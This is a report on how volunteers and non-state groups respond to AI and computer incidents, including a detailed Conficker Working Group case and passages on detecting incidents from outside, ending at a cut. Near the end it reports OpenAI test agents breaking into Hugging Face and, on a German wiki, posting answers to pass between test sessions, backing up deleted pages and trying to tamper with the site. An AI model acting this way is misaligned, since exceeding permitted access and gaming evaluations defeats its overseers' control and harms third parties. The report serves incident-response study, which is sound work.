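# Volunteer and non-state communities in the response to AI incidents

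## AI incidents and the outsiders who respond to them

An AI incident is an event in which the failure or misuse of an AI system causes harm or breaks the limits set for the system. The companies that build and run AI systems are mostly responsible for dealing with incidents, and governments have begun to write rules for them, but people with no official role also do some of this work. In computer security, researchers, network operators, nonprofits and volunteers have often seen an attack first, and have sometimes organised the response before any authority did. Similar people now look for weaknesses in AI systems, keep public records of the harm these systems cause, and test models independently of the developers that train them. A non-state responder is a person or body outside government that acts on an incident in a system it does not own, and a volunteer is a non-state responder who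 works unpaid.

### What counts as an incident

The founders of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that grew out of a spreadsheet begun around 2018, chose the word "incident" over several alternatives. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) reviews the terms they rejected. "Accidents" and "malfunctions" leave out intentional harm. "Vulnerabilities" and "hazards" are conditions, not events, and "crashes" and "recalls" are too specific.

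An AI incident may begin with a malfunction or with misuse. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives examples of both: a chatbot that encourages a user's delusions or self-harm, and a state that runs hacking operations through several accounts with an AI provider. In the second case, the AI system may be working properly.

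AI agents can also cause trouble by going beyond their task. An agent is an AI model with tools and a goal, which acts over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity problems broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to RadarFirst, a software vendor that summarised the two companies' statements, the agents chained several security holes together and reached some internal datasets and service credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

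Attacks on AI systems, such as the theft of a model or the poisoning of its training data, are somewhat distinct from AI incidents. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) distinguishes safety work, which protects outsiders from the AI system, from security work, which protects the system from malicious outsiders. The two overlap. For example, hidden text on a web page that hijacks an agent is an attack, and it also causes an AI incident if the agent does damage. How people label an event affects who will talk about it. McGregor observed that companies collaborate on security problems but find accident records awkward to share because the records also bear on product liability. That reluctance is one reason to have public databases run by outsiders.

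A flaw is a weakness in an AI system that could lead to an incident, whether or not it is a security hole. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting system, uses "flaw" as its broadest term, covering problems with or without malicious intent, whether or not they have caused harm yet. For example, a prompt that defeats the safeguards of several companies' models is a flaw as soon as a researcher finds it, and an incident occurs when somebody uses it to do harm.

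A near miss is an event that caused no incident but could foreseeably have done so. For example, a test environment might have an open route to the internet for a week without any of the AI agents inside using it. Official definitions differ on whether near misses count as incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compared them in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* and found that actual harm is required by both the European Union's AI Act and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose wording many others borrow. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm". A draft international standard, which Garris presented in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, covers any event that "results or can result in harm".

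Practice in older industries supports recording near misses. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) points to aviation, where international rules require investigators to examine near misses without assigning blame, and to banking, where the Basel II framework treats near-miss data as an input to risk management. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

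Legal definitions tend to be narrower than everyday ones because they trigger duties. California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced ("frontier") models, counts loss of control of such a model as a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and materially raises catastrophic risk. The law might therefore not require a company to report an agent that breaks into a stranger's servers and injures nobody. The public would then hear of the break-in only if the company chose to disclose it or outsiders reported it.

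### Control incidents, and why the US government says "super intelligence"

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains the fullest official definition of an agent acting beyond its task. Three US agencies published this voluntary guidance in October: NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, described it as the government's most detailed advice on securing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test models.

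In a control incident, as the agencies define it, one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These limits may be explicit or implicit, and may define the task or preserve human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. For example, an agent that pays a firm's invoices might send money to a stranger. If the agent broke its spending rules without anyone prompting it, this is a control incident. If an adversary hid instructions to pay in an invoice, it is an attack, and if an employee used the agent to embezzle, it is misuse. The loss is the same in each case, but responders have to look for the cause in different places.

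A control incident may affect no one outside the company, and it can happen during development, testing or ordinary use. The AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident is one in which a system or its information is the target. The July break-in was both, since the agents compromised another organisation's computers. An agent that moves machinery or contacts outsiders without permission causes a control incident without any hacking. NSA's own announcement is worded slightly more loosely than the joint text. It refers to actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent, such as unsanctioned network activity, the removal of sensitive data and the compromise of systems (NSA, 2026).

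"Loss of control" is an older term than "control incident" and refers to something more serious. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) use it in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* for situations in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences. A control incident can be much smaller and end within minutes.

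The agencies write "SI control incident", using SI ("super intelligence") to mean AI, not the hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities that the technology industry usually means by the word. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), President Donald Trump signed an executive order on 29 September to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, reported that the order applies to federal agencies' non-statutory documents and keeps the existing legal definition of AI, so the new name covers the same systems as the old one. California's governor has told state agencies to keep using "AI". Anyone searching the record needs both terms. For example, Raunak and Cihon spoke about "AI incident management" at a May 2026 workshop, but NIST's November bulletin on it is titled *Workshop on SI Incident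 Management* (2026).

### Where organised response came from

Organised response to computer incidents goes back to the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine without needing other software to carry it. *The Morris Worm*, a retrospective, reports that it was released at about 8:30 p.m. on 2 November 1988 from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). "We are currently under attack," a student at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in an email that night. Within 24 hours the worm had reached an estimated 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet. According to Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024), Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, wrote the worm, and it infected machines running Berkeley Unix.

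No institution had the job of responding. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analyzed the worm and developed fixes, but they had no dependable way to distribute them. They sent the fixes by email, which did not reach some of the sites that had disconnected from the network for safety.

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research arm of the US military, formed the Computer Emergency Response Team after a post-mortem meeting at the National Computer Security Center. APRICOT's conference slide *The Beginning of the CERT Coordination Center* gives the team's purpose as "a focal point for the computer security concerns of Internet users". The team, now called the CERT Coordination Center or CERT/CC, is based at Carnegie Mellon University. It had government money and paid university staff but no authority to give orders, so its usefulness depended on people choosing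 to report to it and take its advice. Longpre and colleagues surveyed the systems that 12 bodies and programmes, including CERT/CC, use to receive reports about AI.

Other countries set up national response teams over the following years, and in 1990 a group of teams founded an international forum, FIRST, to find and trust one another. From the late 1990s on, encouraged by a US presidential directive, industries built their own information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs), through which companies in one sector, such as banking, exchange warnings. McGregor counts about 19 of them.

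Written guidance on incident response has mostly been for insiders. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traced NIST's incident-response documents from 1991 to the latest revision in 2025 and identified their audience as organisations' own incident response teams. So far, the new AI documents do not define a role for outsiders either. The draft standard that Garris presented specifies what a report should contain, but not who should report or to whom. NIST's November bulletin lists the responsibilities of developers, deployers (the organisations that put a model to use) and users as still to be clarified, and does not mention outside responders.

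### Five kinds of outside responder

People often call all of these outsiders volunteers. Most of them draw a salary from somebody.

Ad hoc coalitions form around a single emergency, then dissolve or fade. The best-known example is the Conficker Working Group, which brought companies and researchers together in 2009 to fight the Conficker worm. Members usually stay on their employers' payroll while they help, so they are volunteers only in the sense that nobody obliges them to take part. They can continue only as long as their employers allow it.

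Permanent nonprofits do the same work every day. The Shadowserver Foundation collects data on infected and exposed computers across the internet and sends free reports to the operators of the affected networks. It started as a group of volunteers and now employs staff, who need funding even in years with few incidents.

Volunteer reserves come closest to the ordinary meaning of "volunteer". The Michigan Cyber Civilian Corps, for example, is made up of trained, unpaid civilians, most with day jobs in technology, whom the state can call on after a cyberattack. Reserves are also the least independent of government, because the state decides when they go in and gives them the authority to act.

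Some outsiders respond to AI incidents by recording them in databases. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, and human editors review it. The database had 6,173 reports by May 2026. Submitters are unpaid, but incident databases generally need some paid editing and engineering to keep running.

Evaluators independent of the developer test AI models and sometimes examine what went wrong with them. One example is METR, a nonprofit whose paid researchers measure what AI agents can do on their own. The October guidance encourages developers to work with such evaluators, but evaluators can see inside a company's systems only as far as the company allows.

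### The stages of a response

Response to an incident has six stages, which overlap in practice. Investigation often starts while an incident is still spreading, and a group may form before anyone has made a formal report.

| Stage | What happens | Who can normally act |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Somebody sees signs of failure or misuse | Anyone who meets the effects; developers and operators through their logs |
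| Report | The finder tells those who can do something about it | Anyone, though the recipient decides what to do next |
| Organise | Responders agree on tasks and on rules for sharing information | Anyone whom the others trust |
| Contain | Responders stop the incident from spreading or doing further harm | Whoever controls the model, account, server or network |
| Clean up | Owners repair affected systems so that the threat is gone, which specialists call remediation | The owners, with tools and warnings from outsiders |
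| Investigate | Somebody establishes what happened and why | Those who hold the logs, outsiders they invite, and authorities with legal powers |

NIST, NSA and CISA divide the work differently, into preparing, detecting, responding, recovering and reporting. Their order suits a company that owns the system, because the company can shut an agent down straight away and tell others later. An outsider has to report early because someone else controls the agent. Outsiders also need a separate stage for organising, since a group of strangers starts without the manager and budget that a company's response team already has.

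Outsiders can contribute most at the beginning of an incident. Sidhu and colleagues point out that signs of an AI incident may be scattered across cloud providers, partner companies and the applications built on a model, so no single organisation sees them all. Some harms are so diffuse that only the people who suffer them can report them.

A developer that runs a model on its own servers has an advantage over outsiders in containing an incident, because only the developer can suspend an account or withdraw the model, and it can do so within minutes. Breaking into someone else's computer to stop an attack is a crime in many countries, even when the motive is good. Outsiders can still act on systems they control, for example by blocking traffic on their network or removing a file from their website. The developer loses its advantage with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone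 can download and run. Nobody can recall the copies once they are in circulation, so containment depends on the many separate parties who host them or carry their traffic.

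## A full case from cybersecurity: the Conficker Working Group

Conficker was a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from November 2008 and let its author send them commands. No company or government controlled all the internet addresses those commands could come from, so cutting the author off took more than a hundred organisations. The people who brought them together became known as the Conficker Working Group. They kept the author from reaching most of the infected machines but never managed to clean those machines up.

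The fullest account is the Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), commissioned by the US Department of Homeland Security and based on interviews with 15 members. It discusses mistakes openly, but it is an insiders' account, because core members corrected the draft and helped write the recommendations. According to Senki's *Conficker Working Group*, an archive of the group's papers, two of the interviewees also helped get the project funded. The other main account is *Conficker Summary and Review* (2010) by Piscitello, who worked on security at ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the internet's domain names.

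### How infected machines received orders

On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an urgent patch for a hole in Windows that let a worm spread without any action by the user. Conficker appeared four weeks later. For most of 20 November, sensors at SRI International, a nonprofit research institute, recorded about 3,000 infected machines an hour trying to break in, which was roughly the usual level. By nine the next morning they were recording 115,000 an hour. The patch stopped the worm wherever people installed it, but the security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the patch in January 2009.

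The infected machines formed a botnet, a network of computers that one person can command from a distance. The machines in older botnets contacted a few fixed addresses, and defenders had become good at blocking those. Conficker used addresses that changed every day:

1. Each infected machine ran a formula that produced a list of 250 random-looking domain names for that day. Every machine with the same version of the worm produced the same list.
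2. The author ran the same formula in advance, registered one of the names and put a server there.
3. The machines tried the names on the list, and those that reached the server downloaded whatever file it offered.
4. Each machine checked the file's digital signature and ran the file only if the author's secret key had signed it.

Researchers recovered the formula from the worm's code, so they could work out the list for any future date. If they registered all 250 names first, the worm's author could not use any of them for a server. The infected machines instead contacted a sinkhole, a server run by defenders that receives the traffic meant for the controller. The sinkhole recorded the internet address of each machine that connected, which helped researchers estimate the size of the botnet and find infected networks. The signature check prevented the defenders from using the names they held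 to send the machines software to remove the worm.

Conficker's author released several versions, which companies labelled differently. Microsoft used "D" for the version that the Rendon Group and most Working Group members called C. The labels below are the Rendon Group's.

| Version | First seen | Names generated a day | Top-level domains | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21 November 2008 | 250 | 5 | Spread through the hole in Windows |
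| B | 29 December 2008 | 250 | 8 | Also spread through USB sticks and weak passwords |
| C | Late February or early March 2009 | 50,000, from 1 April | 116 | Machines could pass updates to one another |
| E | 7 April 2009 | None of its own | None | Reached version C machines directly and installed fake security software |

A top-level domain is the last part of an internet name, such as .com or .cn, and the organisation that runs it is called a registry. The Rendon Group usually gives the number of top-level domains for version C as 116, while Microsoft and ICANN counted 110.

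### From one company's bill to a shared effort

Defenders had tried this method shortly before. In November 2008 the security company FireEye and its partners registered the domain names that another botnet, Srizbi, was due to contact. They kept the botnet's owners out for about two weeks, but then they ran out of money and the owners regained control.

The work on Conficker began just as precariously. Support Intelligence, a security company, was registering 500 domain names a day (250 each for versions A and B) and paying for them itself. Microsoft's account, reprinted in CircleID's *The Story of Conficker and the Industry Response*, puts the commercial cost of registering that many names at thousands of dollars a day, with no end in sight. Several companies contributed. On 28 January 2009, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for financial relief, and the Shadowserver Foundation set up a mailing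 list for those working on the problem. The list started with nine people, nearly all of whom knew one another.

The cost problem was solved after T.J. Campana of Microsoft personally asked Rodney Joffe of Neustar, the company that ran .biz, for help with the .biz names on the list. Joffe asked ICANN to waive the fees it normally charged on registrations. ICANN said it had never received such a request, but it agreed and later waived its fees for all Conficker names. Most of the registrars, the companies that sell names to the public, did not charge the group either. The waiver removed a daily bill that one company could not sustain, and handling the names became routine work for the registries. Many of the people the Rendon Group interviewed saw the waiver as a key reason for their success.

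On 3 February, several of those involved briefed ICANN's senior managers at an Atlanta conference on threats to the domain name system. Microsoft, the FBI and ICANN's legal department attended, as did Verisign, Neustar and Afilias, three companies that together managed five of the eight top-level domains the worm then used. They agreed that researchers would generate the daily lists and the registries would block the names. ICANN would contact the registries that run country domains, and its lawyers would look at exempting the other registries from contract terms that stood in the way. ICANN later turned this improvised exemption into a standing procedure, the Expedited Registry Security Request, which lets a registry ask for a contractual waiver for steps it takes, or has already taken, against a threat.

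Members were particularly worried about China's registry because it has close ties to the government and .cn was among the domains in version B. They prepared their request carefully. The Chinese authorities answered soon after a public holiday and blocked all the names. But China kept its own sinkhole data, and members later quarrelled over whether to exchange data with China.

The group needed to store its data somewhere that competing members would accept. A list of infected machines is valuable to companies that sell clean-up services, and to criminals looking for vulnerable computers. At first, various members ran separate sinkholes. In early February the group moved the data to the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), which most members regarded as neutral and which provided terabytes of storage. Companies could contribute data there under agreements that limited who saw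 it and for what purpose. The arrangement persuaded competitors to share, although several researchers felt afterwards that nobody had made full use of the data. AI developers comparing their records of an attack that affected several of them would probably have the same difficulty agreeing where to store those records, since logs of what users and agents did are at least as sensitive.

### Fifty thousand names a day

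Microsoft announced the group on 12 February 2009 and offered $250,000 for information leading to the arrest of the worm's author. By that day the group had registered every domain name the worm would use over the next ten days. Four days later researchers found B++, a modified version B that could accept an update without contacting any domain name, so the author was evidently following the defenders' work.

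Version C was a much larger rewrite. From 1 April, each infected machine would generate 50,000 domain names a day and try 500 of them. Most of the names were under country domains, whose registries follow their own national laws and have varying technical resources. SRI published an analysis of the new version by 8 March, which left just over three weeks to prepare.

ICANN had never tried to coordinate an emergency with all the country registries before. Some of its contact details were out of date or led to people who had no power to act. The group wrote a briefing pack that explained the threat and what each registry should do, and ICANN's staff gave each registry its own list of domain names. One registry accused ICANN of threatening it. Others would not act without a court order, even though the list changed every day. According to Microsoft, all 110 top-level domains were cooperating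 by 1 April. The Rendon Group writes that the "vast majority" cooperated, but that a few registries objected that the request would break domestic rules. The Rendon Group's version is more likely to be right, since Piscitello, who worked for ICANN, also describes registries that held out for a court order.

Meanwhile, the group made mistakes in its older and easier task. On 10 and 17 March, it failed to register a name that version B machines were due to contact. Conficker's author was ready both times and moved more machines to version C. The Rendon Group attributes such mistakes mainly to human error, for example in generating the lists. (It mentions three missed names in another passage, but its chronology and later research on the botnet both give two occasions.) "We've lost the battle from a/b to c," one member wrote to the group on 19 March. This was too pessimistic, since most machines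 still had the older versions, but nearly a million computers moved to version C in all.

April 1 passed quietly, although newspapers and television had treated it as a likely doomsday. The working group had told reporters that it expected nothing dramatic. According to the Rendon Group, the defenders blocked all the domain names that day.

### What one missed name was worth

The damage from a missed domain name depended on how many names each infected machine tried. Figures in this passage without a named source are this report's own calculations from the published counts.

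A machine with version A or B tried all 250 names on its daily list, so if the defenders missed one name, the worm's author could use it to reach every machine with that version that was online that day. A machine with version C picked 500 names at random out of 50,000, so it had a 1 in 100 chance of trying any given name. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009) gives the same 1%. If the defenders missed *k* names and the worm's author registered all of them, the share of machines that tried at least one was about 1 − 0.99^*k*.

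| Names missed in a day | Machines with version A or B that could reach the author | Machines with version C that could reach the author |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 1% |
| 10 | All | About 10% |
| 100 | All | About 63% |

In March 2009 the group had to cover about 15,500 domain names for versions A and B, or 500 a day. It missed two, a success rate of about 99.99%, and Conficker's author still got through both times. Few volunteer efforts could promise to do better. With version C, a single slip would have done much less harm, but slips were far more likely because there were 50,000 names a day.

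The larger danger with version C was a registry that refused to take part. If the names fell evenly across 116 top-level domains, each domain received about 430 a day. By registering all of one day's names under an uncooperative country's domain, the worm's author could have reached nearly 99% of the version C machines within a day. Registering one new name a day would have cost less and reached about 26% of the machines within 30 days, somewhat below the "third" that Symantec estimated. These figures assume that every machine was online each day and that nobody took the author's server down, so the real numbers would have been lower.

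### Why the names stopped mattering so much

Machines infected with version C could also update one another. Each scanned the network for other infected machines and could copy a newer file directly from one of them if the file carried the author's signature. This peer-to-peer route did not use domain names, so the registries could not block it.

It also removed the protection that the 1% figure seemed to offer. Researchers saw over a million internet addresses with version C in April 2009. One missed domain name would have put a new file on roughly 10,000 machines, and each of those could then have passed it on. Symantec pointed out that by starting from that 1%, the author would reach many more machines than by direct downloads alone. Even blocking every domain name would not have been enough, because the author needed to reach only a few machines by some other means.

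The worm's author used this route within about a week. On 7 or 8 April, version E began to spread among the version C machines. It installed a program that sent spam, and scareware, a fake antivirus program that frightens people into paying for useless protection. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), a study of the botnet based on the group's sinkhole records, reports that the scareware cost $50 to $100 and that close to a million people bought it. In 2011 the FBI and police in several other countries arrested people linked to the scareware ring, which had taken $72 million.

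Some members came to believe that the 50,000 domain names had been a decoy to wear them out. But blocking the older versions' names was still worthwhile, because version C spread by updating machines that already had version B. Each day that the group blocked every name, it kept millions of computers out of the peer-to-peer network. Many members therefore thought the fight over versions A and B mattered more than the better-known one over version C.

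The group's method worked as long as the worm's author had to go through something that a cooperative organisation controlled. Version C removed that point of control, much as releasing an open-weight model removes it for the developer.

### Did anyone authorise this?

No law gave the Working Group power over domain names, but this private group of companies and researchers, mostly American, decided which names the rest of the world could not use, and sometimes which websites went offline.

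That objection is weak for most of the names, which were strings of letters that nobody had registered or was likely to want. Blocking them deprived no owner of anything, and the registries that did so were acting within domains they already ran.

Names that somebody already owned were more difficult. The formula sometimes produced the address of a real website, which members called a collision. In March, for example, version B machines were due to contact a name belonging to Southwest Airlines, and the traffic might have overwhelmed the airline's site. Southwest pointed the name at one of the group's sinkholes in time. In less clear cases, members researched the site, and if they could not verify that it was legitimate, the registrar or registry took it down. Registrars and registries also took down sites that turned out to be spreading other malware or spam, although this went beyond Conficker.

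Some legitimate sites went down by mistake. The Rendon Group describes these cases as rare and writes that members discussed each complaint and quickly returned the site to its owner. It considers the error rate surprisingly low for such a hurried operation. That may well be true, but it gives no count, and it interviewed only members of the group. Piscitello writes that no one formally tracked or audited what the responders did. Owners who never worked out why their site had vanished, or whom to ask, would not have complained, so members would have no complaint from them to recall.

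The registries that insisted on a court order offered a stronger safeguard, but even a day's delay could have let the worm's author register a name first. Some analysts say Chinese authorities went to the other extreme and took over names that were already registered without first checking who had registered them. The group's practice lay in between, and it was reasonable for unregistered names. For live websites, a public list of takedowns and a named person to hear complaints would have let others check the claim of a low error rate. One security expert warned ICANN that the community had enjoyed some leeway because this was the first time, and that people would judge a single mistake more harshly next time.

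### What the group did not manage

All but one of the interviewees thought the group had at least partly succeeded in preventing a major attack. The evidence is weaker than their confidence suggests, because Conficker's author never seems to have tried very hard to use the botnet, even when the peer-to-peer route was open. The group's work and the press coverage may have been deterrents, or the author may have wanted only to rent out the machines. The record does show that the author reached few of the machines infected with versions A and B after the group began blocking domain names.

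Members bluntly criticized the group's efforts to clean infected computers, and one called them an "absolute failure." In February, some had expected that they would only need to hold off the worm's author until people installed the patch and ran removal tools. But the worm disabled automatic updates and blocked security companies' websites, and an infected USB stick could reinfect a computer that had just been cleaned. The group didn't start a cleanup team until after 1 April. Internet providers could have warned their customers, but the group reached them only through members who happened to know someone there. A year after the outbreak, between 5 and 13 million computers were still infected with version A or B.

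The numbers fell slowly after that, and Asghari and colleagues still found nearly a million infected machines after six years. In a typical country the number fell by about 37% a year, and in many countries it fell more slowly than people were replacing their old versions of Windows. National centres set up to help people clean their computers made no visible difference. Some infections lasted longer than an ordinary office would keep a computer. *Practical Considerations for Legacy Commodity Malware Cleanup in OT* (Carhart and Hoff, July 2026) describes old malware that had persisted in industrial networks for years and sometimes decades. *We Wrote an Academic Paper on Conficker in 2026* (Carhart, 2026) explains that investigators commonly find between 10 and 70 different worms at such a site, on machines that are too old for modern security software and that the operator cannot safely switch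 off.

The group also never agreed on when to stop. Members raised the question on a conference call in February 2009, before most of the country registries had joined, and left it open. Nearly all those registries promised to keep blocking names until the end of 2009, some with little enthusiasm, and several then dropped out because of the staff time required or legal doubts. By 2021 only 2 of the 110 were still taking part, according to *Does the DGA work?* (Ziegast, 2021), a talk by the sinkhole's operator. Nobody hoped to contain version C by then. The prepared lists of names had run only to 2020, because no one had expected to need them longer, and when volunteers generated a new list for version C, two programs produced different results. Computers infected with versions A and B were still contacting the sinkhole about 500 times a second.

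The group's size also caused problems. By late March at least 300 people were on the main mailing list. The group needed many of them, particularly those from the country registries, but so many people could not make decisions together, and some members suspected that the worm's author was reading the list. In mid-March the group had already split into teams for malware analysis, domain names, sinkhole data, press and other work, with a core of about a dozen people making the main decisions. Nearly everyone thought the split was right and should have happened sooner. But the teams did not always tell one another what they were doing, and even some of the leaders lost track of the overall effort.

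Credit was a constant source of friction among members. On 6 February, before the official announcement, an article reported that two companies planned to block Conficker names, and other members complained that the companies were taking credit for everyone's work. The group then asked people not to talk to reporters. Some did anyway, while others wondered why they had to keep quiet when colleagues were briefing governments and paying clients. Nobody had the authority to settle the matter, and one member said people would quit if anyone tried to force them.

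The group started quickly because it relied on friendships, but this also left useful people out. One researcher, who joined more than a month late, said "nobody invited us". Another expert never took part because nobody asked him and he did not think to ask. No one from SRI belonged to the group when SRI released its analysis of versions A and B, which members passed around in February.

The US government contributed little directly. Members alerted the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and intelligence agencies through people they knew, often without telling one another. US-CERT, the government's computer emergency team, joined the mailing list only in mid-March. Most interviewees who discussed the subject complained that the government received information but did not share any in return. Some were angry to learn that officials had presented the group's research word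 for word in classified briefings without naming its source. This was discourteous and also risky, because analysts who saw the same finding twice could mistake the repetition for independent confirmation. The government did help indirectly by funding SRI's research. President Barack Obama later cited the "disorganized response to Conficker" as a reason to reform federal cybersecurity, which members took as a criticism of the agencies rather than of the group.

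### What the members recommended

Interviewees most often advised preparing for a long effort. One had put off some technical work because it would take six months and he did not expect the group to last that long. By the end, several people were burned out. The recommendations therefore call for rotating duties and for a paid staff of two or three to keep track of tasks while volunteers supply the expertise. Nobody suggested a paid staff larger than four or five.

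Members disagreed about whether paid staff would have prevented the missed names in March, but adding a second check demonstrably helped. After March, the group prepared its lists months ahead and verified each name again just before the machines were due to contact it. When a database error later that spring left several names unregistered, the people doing the final check caught them in time.

Other recommendations follow from the quarrels of 2009. A future group should agree early on how members may use shared data, what they may publish and who gets the credit. It should keep the data at a neutral site, set up specialist teams from the start and record its decisions as it goes. It should also have an official channel for warning the US government. The advice on leadership is less coherent. The Rendon Group recommends both a leadership team with a formal way of making decisions and consensus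 without hierarchy, but does not explain how a group would combine the two.

None of the interviewees wanted a permanent organisation to handle every threat. They expected each emergency to need different people, and preferred small groups that could form quickly with shared tools and existing contacts. ICANN proposed a permanent response team for the domain name system, but Piscitello cautioned against replacing voluntary efforts with formal ones, since some people can take part only informally, for political, legal or personal reasons.

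The Rendon Group asked several members whether they could have handled two such threats at once, and neither plan fully resolves that question. One member thought they would have found a way, and another thought they had no chance. A third believed that a second threat had already come at the same time, a botnet called Zeus that criminals used to make large profits: "One reason Zeus got so big was we were all working on Conficker."

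## Noticing an incident from outside

People who do not run a system cannot read its logs, so they learn of an incident from its effects on computers they do control or from the traces it leaves in public. Computer security has routine ways of looking for such effects, but they work best against attacks that resemble earlier ones. The researchers who found thousands of AI agents on a German website in 2026 had no such routine, and almost nobody visited the site.

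### Decoys and scans

SRI caught Conficker on its first night because it had set up decoy machines to attract worms. A decoy, often called a honeypot, is a computer on the internet that does no real work. Nobody has a legitimate reason to contact it, so its owner can treat every attempt as suspicious. The owner can also let an attacker into a closed environment and watch what the attacker installs. Decoys are good at catching anything that tries addresses at random, as Conficker did, but an attacker who targets one company may never touch them.

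Researchers can also scan a network by sending a short, harmless request to every address and recording which machines answer and how. In March 2009 Felix Leder and Tillmann Werner of the Honeynet Project, a volunteer research group, noticed that machines infected with Conficker answered one such request slightly differently from healthy ones. Network owners could then find infected computers without logging in to them. Scanning the whole internet was still slow, but in 2013 a team at the University of Michigan released ZMap, a program that could try nearly all of the roughly four billion addresses then in general use from one computer in under 45 minutes. The Shadowserver Foundation now scans every day for its free reports.

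Both methods partly carry over to AI. In late 2024 Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, put decoys online containing text that a language model would probably act on and an ordinary attack program would ignore. In about three months the decoys logged more than eight million attempts to break in, of which eight seemed to come from AI agents. The number from agents would probably be far higher today, since they have become much better at hacking. Scans can find servers with an AI model left open to the internet, but they can't show what the owner uses the model for.

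### The XZ Utils backdoor

Andres Freund found a backdoor, or hidden way into a system, in March 2024 when nobody was looking for one. It was in XZ Utils, a set of free compression tools that comes with nearly every version of Linux. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had contributed useful work to the project since late 2021, and its overstretched volunteer maintainer had gradually shared control of it with them. Two releases, in February and March 2024, then contained concealed code that on some Linux systems would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through SSH, the service administrators use to log in to servers remotely.

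Freund was a Microsoft engineer who worked on PostgreSQL, a widely used database. He needed an otherwise idle machine to measure small differences in the database's speed, but the SSH service kept using a surprising amount of processor time, even on login attempts that failed immediately because the username was wrong. He timed a failed login at about 0.8 seconds with the new XZ release and 0.3 seconds without it. He traced the delay to the XZ library and remembered that a testing tool had reported odd memory errors a few weeks earlier, after a software update. He examined the library, found the hidden code and published his analysis on 29 March.

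By then the two releases had reached only test and fast-moving versions of Linux, such as Debian's testing branch and Fedora's development version. Most servers run stable versions, which did not yet include them. But Fedora and Ubuntu both had new versions due about four weeks later, in late April, and Jia Tan had been urging both projects to include the new XZ, which would have spread it much more widely.

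Freund remarked on how many coincidences the discovery had needed, and no one can infer from one lucky find how many similar backdoors have gone unnoticed. The slow service was on his own machine and the code was public, so he could trace the symptom to its cause without asking permission. Outsiders rarely have this advantage with AI systems. Someone who notices odd behaviour in a model that a company hosts can usually collect more examples of it, but cannot inspect the model's internals.

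### Fifteen thousand edits to a German wiki

DseWiki is a German-language programming wiki that anyone can edit. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that it had received only about 20 edits in the previous decade. On 24 May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing began posting lists of links there.

Many of the later edits came from agents working on timed research tasks. *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild* (De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia, 2026) describes these tasks in detail. Each agent received a question that required a figure from a public statistics website. After answering, it waited, typically for ten to ninety minutes, and then received a variation of the same question, five or six times in all. The agents remembered nothing once a test was over. Although nobody had asked them to cooperate,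 an agent that had reached the fourth question would write the earlier questions and its answers on the wiki, where an agent still on the second question could read them.

The researchers who found the edits think OpenAI allowed the agents to read websites but not to post on them. If so, the edits were a control incident under the US agencies' October guidance, although the damage was small. The agents also tried to tamper with the site itself. Lukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, called this a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disagreed.

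According to the timeline in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), a moderator noticed the agents' edits on 2 June, nine days after they began. The moderator took them for spam, as a flood of links on a dormant wiki usually is, and started deleting pages. From 16 June, the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week, or nearly 80 an hour. They detected the deletions and made backup copies. When the activity stopped on 22 June, only 292 of the wiki's 4,024 pages had been permanently deleted. The moderator eventually deleted almost everything, but the typical page stayed up for about 15 days.

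The moderator saw the incident early but apparently did not recognise what it was, and had no obvious reason to tell anyone who would. People with no connection to the wiki recognised it about three months after the first edits. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters that Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd found the edits in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by AI agents. They published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* with Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen on 4 September, 103 days after the first edits to DseWiki.

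The July break-in at Hugging Face had prompted their search. They asked Kimi K3, a Chinese AI model, what kinds of website an agent might be able to write to, and its answers included early wikis. They then used a script to look further into each kind. Anyone with an internet connection could have guessed where agents might leave traces and patiently checked. The agents had stopped two months earlier, so the search came too late to limit the damage, but it established that there had been an incident.

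### How the researchers tied the edits to OpenAI

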